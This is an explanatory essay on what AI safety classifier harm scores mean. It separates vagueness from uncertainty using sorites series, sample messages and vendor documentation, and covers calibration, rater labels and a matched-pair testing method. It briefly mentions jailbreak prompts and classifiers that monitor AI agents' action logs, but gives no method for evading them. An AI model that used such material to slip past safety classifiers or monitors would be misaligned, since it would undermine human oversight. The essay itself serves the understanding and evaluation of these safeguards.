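# Vagueness and uncertainty in AI safety classifier scores

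## What a harm score is, and why the same number can mean two things

A safety classifier is a program that gives a piece of content a number, called a harm score, for each category of harm it covers, such as harassment, threats, sexual material or help with weapons. The content may be a social media post, an image, a request to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply. Scores usually lie between 0 and 1, with higher scores for content that looks more like the harmful kind. A message might score 0.9 for harassment and 0.02 for sexual material.

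Most classifiers learn from examples. People label many items as harmful or harmless, and a training procedure adjusts the program to make its outputs fit those labels. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's article on vagueness describes how a program that sorts pictures of plants produces its output. The middle layers extract features from the picture, the last layer produces a raw score for each class, and a conversion turns the raw scores into a probability distribution. Harm classifiers typically produce their scores in much the same way, so the scores have the form of probabilities. That form doesn't settle what they are probabilities of, or whether people should read them as probabilities at all.

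A score has no effect until someone attaches an action to it. The threshold is the score at which the system takes that action. If a forum's threshold for blocking is 0.8, it blocks a message at 0.81 and posts one at 0.79, just as it would post a harmless message. Operators can set several thresholds on one score, for example sending messages to a human reviewer at 0.5 and blocking them at 0.9. Where to put the thresholds depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake is.

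*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) compares the scores that Hive, a commercial classifier, gave to posts on the social network Bluesky with the fixed thresholds in Bluesky's automatic rules. Some harmful posts narrowly missed a threshold, and the rules treated them the same as a post scoring 0.10. Other posts had scores near 1 in categories for which Bluesky had written no rule, so nothing happened to them. The study traces both failures to the step from continuous scores to yes-or-no decisions. That is plainly right for the missing rules. Near misses are harder to judge because any threshold produces some, and whether a given near miss was a mistake depends on what the few hundredths between its score and the threshold measured.

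Developers use classifiers at three points around an AI model. Before the model answers, a classifier can score the request, and the system refuses if the score is too high. After the model answers, a classifier can score the reply, and the system either withholds it or lets it through. When a model carries out tasks by itself, such as running commands or sending e-mail, a classifier can score the log of its actions, either during the work or days later, and a high score alerts a human. The amount of context differs at each point. A request may arrive alone or with a few earlier messages, while a log can cover hours of activity.

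### A row of insults

Imagine a hundred messages from one person to the same colleague in the same circumstances, each slightly milder than the one before. Message 1 is abusive ("You are vermin and everyone here wants you gone") and message 100 is not ("That wasn't your best idea"). But nobody can say exactly where the abuse stops, because whatever made message 41 abusive is present to nearly the same degree in message 42.

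Philosophers call such a row a sorites series, after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for one: the items are ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbours differ only slightly, and the word is true of the first item and false of the last. Eubulides, in the fourth century BC, is usually credited with the puzzle this creates. If such a small difference can never turn an abusive message into one that isn't, then message 2 is abusive because message 1 is, message 3 is abusive because message 2 is, and so on until "That wasn't your best idea" counts as abuse. That conclusion is absurd, but rejecting the premise is also hard to accept, because in ordinary logic it means that some message in the row is abusive while the next is not. A threshold still divides the row between two neighbouring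 messages.

A term is vague if it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. (In everyday speech "vague" can also mean short on detail, as when someone writes only "you'll regret this", but that is not the sense meant here.) Most of the words in a content policy are vague. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that work from written policies, builds its test conversations from scenarios such as whether a user's repeated provocative posts amount to harassment or to legitimate debate, and when violent video game content crosses into promoting real violence. Each of these questions could have its own row of a hundred cases.

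How abusive a message is depends on how harsh the words are, how often such messages come, who has power over whom, and whether an audience is watching. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats this as part of vagueness, because a term with many dimensions leaves open which features count, how to weigh them, and how much is enough. Two moderators can therefore agree on every fact about a message and still disagree about how abusive it is.

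Uncertainty, unlike vagueness, means not knowing a fact that would settle whether the content is harmful. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* gives the example of a stadium. Whether it holds at least a given number of people is a precise question, but observers may lack the information to answer it. Charles Sanders Peirce drew this contrast in a 1902 dictionary entry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* quotes. For Peirce, a vague proposition leaves some cases uncertain because the speakers' habits of language never settled them, not "in consequence of any ignorance of the interpreter".

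Ambiguity is different from both vagueness and uncertainty, though people often confuse it with vagueness. An ambiguous expression has separate meanings. "I'm going to shoot you at noon" is alarming from most people but routine from a wedding photographer. The sender can clear this up by saying which meaning was intended, but no sender can make a borderline insult a clear one by announcing what "abusive" means. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does class vagueness as a kind of ambiguity, one with many precise readings that lie close together, like "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm". Whether vagueness counts as ambiguity makes little difference to someone using a classifier. The photographer knows which meaning was intended, so in practice the message is a case of uncertainty.

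### Messages A and B

Suppose a classifier has one category, abusive messages, which covers threats as well as insults. Two messages reach it.

Message A reads "Tonight I'm coming to your house to finish you". It is either a real threat or a line from a game that two friends play. The classifier receives only the text, which fits both readings. The two are equally likely, so the score is 0.5.

Message B, "You really are a clown, aren't you", also scores 0.5. One colleague sent it to another after a botched presentation. The classifier has the full context: the whole conversation, the colleagues' history, their usual tone with each other and the recipient's reaction, which was to wince and then laugh. The message comes from the middle of the row of insults, and competent speakers who know all of this still hesitate over whether to call it abusive.

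Message A is clearly abusive if the threat is real and clearly not abusive if it is a quotation. We can't tell which because we are missing a fact about the sender. With message B, we aren't missing any facts about the sender, but the meaning of "abusive" isn't precise enough to settle whether the message qualifies.

What the 0.5 could mean for message B depends on what vagueness is, which philosophers dispute. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, counts three theories among the most popular. On the epistemic theory, there is a sharp boundary between abusive and not abusive somewhere in the row of insults, so message B is one or the other, but nobody can find out which. On the degree theory, truth comes in degrees, and "message B is abusive" may be half true. On supervaluationism, usage allows several ways of making "abusive" precise. Message B counts as abusive on some of them but not on others,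 so the sentence is neither true nor false. The phrase "degree of membership", meaning how fully content falls under a category on a scale from 0 to 1, fits the degree theory. There is a long-running dispute about whether a single number can represent both a degree of membership and a probability.

An old example by Bezdek shows why the difference matters when someone has to act. In the version on a Princeton course page, *Relationship of fuzzy classifiers to statistical classifiers and neural classifiers*, a person dying of thirst in the desert gets two bottles. One is labelled as having a membership of 0.9 in the class of non-poisonous drinking water. The other is labelled as having a 90% probability of being pure drinking water and a 10% probability of being poison. The first turns out to be swamp water and the second poison, as one in ten bottles with that label would be. Most people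 would rather have the swamp water. The comparison is slightly unfair because poison is also far worse than swamp water, which accounts for some of the preference.

The two readings are easy to confuse because both run from 0 to 1 and put doubtful cases in the middle. Dubois (2011), in *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States*, distinguishes a degree of truth, which is how far a description applies to a precise situation, from a degree of belief, which is how well the description fits the information an agent has. A degree of belief can change while the situation stays the same. The two have become mixed in classification. UCGIS, an American university consortium for geographic information science, attributes this partly to probability theory, whose tools are so well developed that people have often used them for vague concepts too.

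### What further facts would do

Messages A and B differ in how their scores would respond to more facts. If a good classifier also read the fifty messages before message A, the score should drop to nearly 0 if they show two friends trading lines from the game, and rise to nearly 1 if they show a quarrel over money and a photograph of the recipient's front door. Message B's score should stay where it is, because the message would still be a middling insult even after someone reread the conversation and interviewed both colleagues.

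The difference between messages like A and messages like B does not show up in average scores. If we investigate a thousand messages like A, about 500 will end up near 1 and 500 near 0, so the average will still be 0.5 even though almost none of the messages stayed there. A thousand messages like B will also average 0.5, but because their individual scores haven't changed. Extra context therefore helps a great deal, but only with messages like A. A classifier that reads a long log will encounter fewer of these than one that reads a single request, but just as many messages like B.

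This further-facts test rests on the philosophical distinction between relative and absolute borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a boy who may or may not be obese. People cannot tell by looking, so his mother calculates his body mass index, and where that leaves doubt, she checks a weight-for-height chart. He is a borderline case relative to each method that fails to settle the question. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method could settle it, which would suggest that the problem lies in the concept of obesity rather than in the measurements. Message A is borderline relative to the text, while Message B is an absolute borderline case, or close to one.

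One limit of the test is that a case can be both vague and uncertain. A listener judging "Safia is tall" may be unsure of Safia's height and also of how much height "tall" requires, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes that mixture as typical. Suppose there is an even chance that the clown message is a quotation from the game. More facts would then move its score either to 0 or to the middle of the scale, where it would stay.

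*A Model of Multi-Agent Consensus for Vague and Uncertain Beliefs* (2016) measures vagueness and uncertainty separately. It divides a person's probability among three truth values (true, borderline and false). The vagueness of the belief is the probability on "borderline". Its uncertainty is the entropy of the distribution, −Σ p log₂ p, a standard measure in bits that is 0 when all the probability is on one value and about 1.58 when it is divided equally among the three. The measures for the messages here are as follows.

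| Message | True | Borderline | False | Vagueness | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: threat or quotation | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| B: borderline insult, context known | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Borderline insult or quotation | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The third message is as uncertain as A and half as vague as B. The model is coarse because it gives every borderline case the same middle value and requires somebody to decide which cases are borderline. That boundary may itself be vague. But the model shows that two numbers can record the difference between uncertainty and vagueness, which is lost in a single score of 0.5.

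If the sender of message A has closed the account and vanished, the score may stay at 0.5 permanently. The case is still one of uncertainty, because the test is whether the missing facts would settle the score, even if nobody can obtain them. People may mistake uncertainty for vagueness when they give up looking for an answer. For example, one can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even though the question sounds unanswerable.

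Nor does every change of score come from a fact of the relevant kind. If a policy team rules that "clown" counts as abuse between colleagues, message B goes to 1, but the team has made a decision about the word and discovered nothing about the message. Written policies are full of such decisions. Those behind *CoPE* (2025), a small language model for labelling content, each contain a definition, a list of what violates the policy, a list of exceptions and a set of borderline examples, and the labels are binary. When the researchers behind *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave models more detailed policy instructions, the models flagged posts more conservatively and closer to human judgement. The posts had not changed. So the test must hold the policy fixed and vary only the ordinary facts about the message, its sender and its setting. (An epistemicist, who believes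 in the hidden edge, will want the same restriction, since the location of the edge would otherwise count as one more missing fact.)

Disagreement between people is a poor substitute for the test, because a split verdict on message A looks the same as a split verdict on message B. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports that human annotators marked as safe several posts that Bluesky had moderated, and flagged some that had narrowly escaped its moderation. Vagueness could explain this, but there are other possible explanations. People who see a post without its context may guess differently about what is missing, or Bluesky's rules may be wrong.

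### Severity and calibration

Neither score of 0.5 measures severity, which is how bad the harm would be. If message A is real, someone may die tonight, while the harm from message B is minor even if the message is abusive. A system that acts on the score alone will treat the two alike, although a small chance of grave harm can deserve more attention than the certainty of a trivial one.

People confuse severity with degree of membership more readily than with probability. The row of insults makes this mistake easy because, towards the middle, both decrease as the wording softens. At the top, severity can increase while degree of membership stays the same. "You are vermin and everyone here wants you gone" is already as clear a case of abuse as there is, so ten viler messages would be worse but not more clearly abusive. A borderline case can also involve a very severe kind of harm. For example,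 a question about a poisonous gas may sit halfway between ordinary chemistry and a request for help with a weapon.

The usual check on a classifier's scores is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often items are labeled "harmful", so about 70% of the items scored 0.7 should have that label. Because calibration compares scores with labels that people gave, a classifier can score messages like A and messages like B at 0.5 and be calibrated on both, as long as half of each group is labeled "harmful".

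## Finding out what a published score measures

Calibration cannot separate messages like A from messages like B, so users of a commercial classifier have to start with what its developer says the score measures. The large companies describe their scores differently. Google's Gemini API blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe. Amazon reports how strongly content matches a definition, Microsoft grades the consequences of showing it, and Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the Perspective API, estimates how readers would perceive it. A threshold that suits one score can be quite wrong for another, even if both run from 0 to 1.

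### Scores described as probability or confidence

Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to the Gemini API's filters, explains that the filters rate the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and block on that rating alone. Google warns developers that content with a low probability of being unsafe can still involve severe harm. In its example, "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader might consider the slashing more severe. Google gives no scores for the pair and doesn't explain why punching would be more likely to count as unsafe, so the example shows only that ranking sentences by probability can give the opposite order from ranking them by severity. Google attaches a similar warning to the four levels in Firebase's *HarmProbability*, a reference page for app developers. The filters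 are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

OpenAI has described its moderation scores differently over the years. A forum thread, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes older documentation that called them the model's confidence that an input violates policy and said they "should not be interpreted as probabilities". When OpenAI released a new model in September 2024, its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) said the scores now more accurately represent the probability that content violates the relevant policies. OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, again describes the scores as "confidence", this time that the input contains content in the category.

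Content can fit a category without being harmful. The violence category covers anything that depicts death, violence or physical injury, and OpenAI's sample result for a frame from a war film gives 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. On OpenAI's definition, 0.86 is confidence that the frame depicts violence, not a measure of how violent the frame is or whether anyone should block it. OpenAI also notes that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

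Some developers read the scores as degrees. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user whose image was flagged at 0.35 for violence asks whether a sexual score of 50% means pornography or a woman in a short skirt. If the score is a probability, it could mean either, since an image of a short skirt and an image too blurred to make out could both score 0.5. A reply points out that OpenAI doesn't publish the scores at which it flags content.

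Some of OpenAI's samples are also hard to read as probabilities. *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, the forum version of OpenAI's 2024 announcement, includes a sample result for a photograph with the text "I want to kill them!". Harassment scores 0.30 and isn't flagged, while threatening harassment scores 0.63 and is. OpenAI defines threatening harassment as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, so a message can't be more likely to be threatening harassment than to be harassment. The sample may be only an illustration, but a forum member who tried the new model on another text got the same reversal, with 0.89 for harassment and 0.92 for threatening harassment. Each category could still be calibrated, because calibration is a property of large groups of items, but the two scores for a single message can't both be the probabilities that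 the definitions describe.

Perspective scores comments for toxicity. In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. An archived copy of the home page, Perspective's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, describes the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, but the meaning of the scores will still matter after that because many existing datasets contain them.

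That likelihood comes from raters' votes. ModsysML's *Google*, a third-party page that reproduces Jigsaw's documentation, explains that three to ten raters tag each training comment as toxic or not, and the label is the rater share, meaning the fraction who said yes. Jigsaw accordingly explains a score of 0.9 as nine in ten people considering the comment toxic. But the same documentation says the model is uncertain about comments that score between 0.3 and 0.7, which is a different claim. If a comment divides readers evenly, a perfect prediction of the rater share is 0.5, with no uncertainty. Message B, the clown insult, could be such a comment.

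Conversation AI, the research initiative behind Perspective, described the first toxicity model as scoring text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic, which sounds more like a degree of match than a level of confidence. Google's technical specification, however, defines the probability score as the level of confidence in the label. It also lists other types of score that a program can request, including a percentile. A percentile of 0.9 would mean only that the comment scored higher than 90% of some test dataset. Google generally advises against using percentiles because they depend on which dataset was used.

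The rater share doesn't measure how toxic each rater found the comment. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants graded comments instead of voting yes or no. They labelled 53% of the dataset "not toxic", 39% "slightly" or "moderately" toxic, and 8% "very" or "extremely" toxic, and they disagreed in some way on 85% of comments. In a yes-or-no vote, "slightly" could count the same as "extremely". Jigsaw treated severity as a separate problem. SJSU's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* describes a contest, open until January 2022, in which entrants scored about 14,000 comments and Jigsaw compared the results with human rankings of pairs of comments.

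### The probability of the word "unsafe"

Developers can also download an open guard model, a language model trained to classify content, and run it themselves. Such a model typically takes a policy and a conversation as input and outputs a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The harm score is usually the probability of the token "unsafe" where the verdict goes.

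If u and s are the model's raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe", and the calculation ignores all other tokens, the harm score is

p = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u − s)).

If the developer counts just the two verdicts, the score depends only on the gap between their raw scores. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Software often divides the raw scores by a setting called temperature before converting them to probabilities, and a temperature of 2 turns the same gap of 2 into 0.73. The score also depends on whether the developer counts other tokens. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "unsafe", 0.10 to "safe" and 0.30 to everything else. A developer who counts every token will report 0.60, and one who counts only the two verdicts will report 0.86.

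The result is the probability of a token. It is informative about the content only because training has made the model's verdicts resemble its training labels. Message A can get 0.5 because half of the similar examples were real threats, and message B can get 0.5 because half of the raters who saw similar insults called them abusive. If the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the score may be even less informative. Once the reasoning concludes that a message is a threat, "unsafe" is the obvious next token, however doubtful the earlier steps were.

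### Google's two scores for one reply

Google's enterprise platform, unlike its Gemini API, scores probability and severity separately. In Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, each category's probability score reflects how likely a reply is to be associated with the harm, and its severity score reflects how harmful the reply might be. Google sorts both scores into the same four levels. Developers choose a blocking level and one of two methods. The default method blocks a reply when either score reaches the chosen level, and the other uses only the probability score. The web console, where developers can adjust the filters without writing code, supports only the probability score.

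In Google's sample output for a blocked reply, the dangerous-content category has a probability of 0.954, which is high, and a severity of 0.434, which is medium. Under the default method, the filter blocks this reply at every level. At the most permissive level, which blocks only on "high", it blocks the reply because of the high probability, since medium severity alone would not be enough.

The method can change whether a reply is blocked. The same reply has a hate-speech probability of 0.110 (negligible) and a hate-speech severity of 0.285 (low). If hate speech were the only category in question, a developer who chose the strictest level through the API would block the reply on severity, but one who chose it in the console would let the reply through.

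Blocking a reply when either score reaches the threshold is cautious, but it doesn't weigh a harm by its probability. Suppose one reply has a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.05, and another has these values swapped. If 0.95 counts as high on both scales, the rule blocks both replies at the most permissive level, although probability times severity is under 0.05 for each. In another of Google's samples, the harassment scores are 0.716 and 0.308, both medium. That reply would pass at that level, although its product is 0.22, more than four times as large. Developers still shouldn't simply multiply the two scores, because Google doesn't specify whether severity means how bad the content would be if it is harmful, or an average over the ways of reading it. For message A, the severity would be near 1 under the first meaning and about 0.5 under the second. Multiplying an average by the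 probability would count the same doubt twice.

In the harassment sample, Google's test prompt asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. Google defines harassment as abuse aimed at another individual, and more facts about the universe would do little to settle whether it is an individual. The probability of 0.716 therefore seems to reflect a partial fit to the word "harassment" more than doubt about what happened.

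The defaults need care as well. Blocking on either score is the default method, but for gemini-2.5-flash and later models the default level is "off", so nothing happens until a developer picks a level. (Elsewhere in the same documentation, Google Cloud still marks medium as the default.)

### Two meanings of "severity"

AWS's *Score definitions* defines a severity score for the content filters and prompt-attack detection in Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI applications. The score can be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. AWS says it measures how strongly the content matches the criteria for a category, and calls it "a property of the content itself" as opposed to the model's certainty. For personal data, AWS instead reports a confidence score, which expresses how certain the model is that, say, a phone number is present. The distinction makes sense because whether a string of digits is somebody's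 phone number is usually a matter of fact, whereas an insult can match the definition of an insult more or less closely.

But "severity" is a misleading name for how strongly something matches a definition, which is a degree of membership. Someone might use a textbook jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training, to obtain a rude limerick about a boss. The prompt would match the definition of a jailbreak perfectly and so deserve a severity of 1, though the harm is trivial. AWS's definition doesn't remove uncertainty either. The classifier still has to estimate how well message A fits the definition of a threat without information about whether it is a quotation, and it outputs no second number to show that the estimate is a guess.

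Microsoft officially uses "severity" in its ordinary sense. Azure AI Content Safety gives each category a level from 0 to 7, meant to indicate how severe the consequences of showing the content would be. But the level descriptions mostly grade wording, explicitness and attitude. For violence, level 3 includes "Some people just need to be slapped", level 4 covers threats and fantasies of violence, and level 7 covers praise for extreme violence. Message A would probably be level 4 whether or not anyone was coming to the house. For self-harm, detailed instructions for suicide are at level 6 and glorification of suicide is at level 7. This order fits the official meaning only if glorification does more damage, which is an empirical claim, and it is at least as plausible that instructions do more.

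The lowest levels of the scale separate different kinds of harmless mentions of a topic. Developers can ask for a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which merges neighbouring levels and is the only scale available for images. Among Microsoft's examples for self-harm, "Oedipus stabbed his eyes in despair" is at level 2, and a message from someone struggling with thoughts of self-harm and asking for advice is at level 3. Both become 2 on the shorter scale, so a service that wanted to offer help to the second person could not find them from the level alone.

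"Severity" can mean how clearly content belongs to a category or how much harm it does. These can differ, because a clear case can do little harm and a borderline case a great deal. Google Cloud's phrase "magnitude of how harmful" could refer to either, so a developer has to test which one Google's severity score measures.

### What the developers report about validation

AWS and Microsoft don't explain alongside their definitions how they checked that the scores have the stated meaning. Google Cloud defines its two scores without reporting a comparison of either with human judgements. Each kind of score would need a different check. A developer can test a probability for calibration. A score for strength of match needs to be compared with graded judgements from people who know the context. Validating Microsoft's stated meaning is much harder, because someone would have to find out what happened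 to the people who saw the content.

OpenAI publishes test results, but they don't test its claim about probability. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a figure called AUPRC for each category, ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how well the scores rank violating items above the rest, and a perfect ranking gets 1. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, even though content that used to score 0.8 would now score 0.4 and violate the policy just as often as before. Mozilla.ai also uses the word "calibrated", without giving evidence for it, in *OpenAI Moderation*, its documentation for a tool that passes content to OpenAI's service.

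### A checklist for reading a score

1. Find the developer's definition and write down what the number is supposed to measure, ignoring its name. Watch for definitions that combine two quantities. In Unitary's *How to select thresholds*, the moderation company Unitary describes its score as how present a characteristic is in the content, then adds that 0.5 may mean 20% confidence in one category and 70% in another.
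2. Find out what the training labels were: one person's yes or no, a rater share, or a grade. Scores tend to follow the labels, whatever the definition claims.
3. Look for rounding. On AWS's scale, blocking at 0.5 and above is the same as blocking at 0.6 and above, because there is nothing in between. Google's samples have a severity of 0.285 as low and one of 0.308 as medium, so a tiny difference can change the level. Use the unrounded score where there is one.
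4. Work out how the system combines scores across categories, sentences or types of score. If each of OpenAI's 13 categories wrongly flagged 1% of harmless items, independently of the others, a system that blocked on any flag would block about 12% of harmless items.
5. Run a trial with matched pairs of messages like A and B.

For the trial, a tester can write perhaps twenty messages of each kind. The tester scores each message like A three times: alone, with context that makes it a real threat, and with context that makes it a quotation. Each message like B is scored with its full conversation, then again with extra details that shouldn't matter. The expected results depend on the score's stated meaning.

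| Stated meaning | Message A, text alone | Message B, full context |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being harmful | About 0.5 | Depends on how the labels treat borderline cases |
| Share of readers who would object | Depends on how many take it for a threat | About 0.5 |
| Strength of match | High if a threat, low if a quotation, so the text alone can't settle it | Middle of the scale |
| Badness of consequences | Very high if real, near 0 if a quotation | Low |

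If both kinds of message score in the middle, a 0.5 can reflect either uncertainty or vagueness, and users can't tell which. If messages like A go to one end while messages like B stay in the middle, the score behaves like a degree of membership. A classifier that is overconfident about threats can also produce this pattern, so it is weak evidence at best. If messages like A stay in the middle and messages like B go to the ends, the score is most likely a probability, with labels that follow a policy for settling borderline cases.

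The trial needs two controls. The first is to reword some messages without changing their meaning and measure how much the score moves. If rewording moves it by 0.2, a shift of 0.1 after adding context can't be attributed to the context. The second is to check that the classifier uses context. Perspective accepts context along with a comment, but according to the documentation that ModsysML reproduces, the context has no effect on the scores. Message A's score would then stay the same because the classifier ignored the context, not because of vagueness.

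A few extra pairs of sentences can show whether a score measures strength of match or consequences. "I'm going to smash your phone" and "I'm going to smash your skull" are equally clear threats, so a score that measures only strength of match should be about the same for both. A score that measures consequences should be much higher for the threat to smash a skull.

The trial should be repeated whenever the classifier changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration. Google Cloud doesn't change the filter for a released model but may change it for the next model.

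## How human labels merge the two quantities, and how to collect labels that keep them apart

The matched-pair trial can show that a score mixes uncertainty with vagueness. Most of the mixing happens in the labels, before training starts. Raters choose between the same two buttons for message A, the possible threat, and message B, the clown insult, and training uses only which button each rater pressed.

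### Why the best score is the chance of the label

Developers usually train a classifier on labels of 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, using a penalty called logarithmic loss, or cross-entropy. If the score is s, the penalty is −ln s when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − s) when it is 0. A score of 0.9 therefore gets a penalty of 0.11 if the label is 1 and 2.30 if it is 0.

Let q be the chance that an item carries the label "harmful". The expected loss is

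L(s) = −q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s),

and its slope is (s − q) / (s(1 − s)). The slope is negative when s is below q and positive when s is above it, so the loss is lowest at s = q. For an item with q = 0.5, a score of 0.5 costs 0.69 on average and a score of 0.9 costs 1.20. Training only approximates this minimum, and a classifier with too few examples can be a long way off, but q is where the loss pushes the score.

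A classifier has to give identical inputs the same score. If it reads only the text, q is an average over all the situations in which that text might occur. Write P(c) for the probability of context c given the text, and r(c) for the rater share among people who know that context. Then

q = Σ P(c) r(c).

Message A has two equally likely contexts, a real threat and a quotation. All raters call the threat abusive and none call the quotation abusive, so q = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Message B has one context, in which half of the raters call it abusive, so q = 1 × ½ = 0.5. The expected loss depends on the labels only through q, so more labels of the same kind would leave both scores at 0.5.

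The formula assumes that raters know the context, or at least guess each context about as often as it occurs. Raters who see only the text may do neither. If they all think message A is slightly more likely to be a real threat than a quotation, and each labels it according to the more likely reading, its rater share is 1. The classifier then learns a score near 1 for a text that is harmless half the time. Nobody would notice this error from the ratings, because they are unanimous.

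### What majority voting does

Many datasets keep only the majority verdict for each item. This changes the classifier's target by an amount that depends on the number of raters. If 60% of raters would call an insult abusive, the chance that a majority calls it abusive is 0.68 with five independent raters and about 0.98 with 101.

A text might be a real threat 60% of the time and a quotation otherwise. Raters who know the context of each use agree on its label, so adding raters doesn't change it.

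| Raters per item | Insult that 60% of raters call abusive | Text that is a real threat 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

Majority voting with informed raters therefore doesn't change uncertainty, but it pushes borderline cases towards 0 or 1. (An insult that splits raters exactly in half stays at 0.5.) A classifier trained on majority votes from panels of 101 could correctly give a score of 0.98 to an insult that only six in ten people consider abusive, so a score that high doesn't mean the insult is a clear case of abuse.

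Other cut-offs can give more erratic results. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of Polish safety classifiers built on texts with an average of seven or eight ratings each. In the evaluation, a text belongs to a category if at least 60% of its raters put it there. If exactly 60% of the public would place a text in the category, it needs five votes to reach the cut-off whether it has seven raters or eight. An eighth rater therefore raises the text's chance of getting the label from 0.42 to 0.59, which moves the target from below 0.5 to above it.

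### Training on all the ratings

Wróbel and colleagues use the cut-off only for evaluation. They train on the share of raters who call a text hateful, so a text with a 66% share gets a lower target than one that all raters call hateful. The formula for logarithmic loss stays the same when a share r replaces the 0 or 1. The loss for that item is lowest at s = r, and over many items with the same text it is lowest at the average share, which is again q.

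Developers can also train the model on the votes one at a time, as ordinary yes-or-no labels. Both this method and training on the vote shares require the raw votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, show that training on labels sampled from the votes has the same expected objective as training on the shares. In their experiments on photographs with many human labels each, the two methods did equally well with all the votes, and single votes did better when only a few were available per photograph.

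Keeping the full distribution of ratings has fairly consistent benefits. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) trained models on these distributions for three datasets of images and text. The models were at least as accurate as those trained on single labels, and the KL divergence between their distributions and the raters', which is 0 when the two match, was 32% lower on average.

Rater disagreement is hard to recover from a model that was not trained on it. Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, trained language models on majority labels for emotions, film reviews and hate speech, then tested whether the models' predictions were less certain for items that had divided the raters. The best technique averaged the outputs of several separately trained models, and the resulting uncertainty had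 a correlation with rater disagreement of only about 0.2 for emotions and film reviews, and much lower for hate speech. Training on all the votes raised the correlations to between 0.29 and 0.375, which is still modest. However, the hate speech data had only about three raters per post. Three people can be unanimous or split two to one, which is a very crude measure of how divided the public would be.

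Developers can instead train on majority labels and correct the model's output later, which takes less work. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) compares this with training on all the ratings, using cyberbullying comments that five people each graded as mild, moderate or severe, and judging by its title, it favors the correction. But developers still need individual ratings for some items to fit the model's output to the raters' distribution.

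None of these methods separates message A from message B, because both have a rater share of 0.5 before anyone averages or votes. Wróbel and colleagues say that shares of 40–60% reflect genuine ambiguity. Their volunteers rated short text samples, so some of those shares could just as well come from missing context, and others will come from chance. With eight raters, a text that divides the public evenly falls in that range only when the vote is four to four, which happens 27% of the time.

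More elaborate statistics don't necessarily separate the two quantities. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) combines training on rater distributions with a Bayesian analysis of the model's uncertainty. Bayesian methods generally compare many versions of a model that fit the training data about equally well. Where the versions disagree, the model has probably seen too few similar examples. This disagreement is useful, but it doesn't measure uncertainty about whether the sender was joking. After training on thousands of examples like A and thousands like B, all the versions would give both a score of 0.5.

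### Splitting the variance

The lost difference is recoverable if raters judge items with the context in front of them. A yes-or-no label with chance q of being 1 has a variance of q(1 − q), which is greatest, at 0.25, when q is 0.5. This variance splits into two parts:

q(1 − q) = average of r(c)(1 − r(c)) + variance of r(c).

The averages are over contexts, weighted by P(c). The first term on the right is disagreement within contexts, or how much people differ once they know the context. The second is variation between contexts, or how much the verdict depends on the context. The equation holds because the first term equals q minus the average of r², the second equals the average of r² minus q², and their sum is q − q².

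| Message | Rater share in each context | q | Total variance | Within contexts | Between contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: threat or quotation | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B: borderline insult, context known | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Borderline insult or quotation | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

The third message is the insult that has an even chance of coming from a game. Finding out where the words came from would leave two-thirds of its variance.

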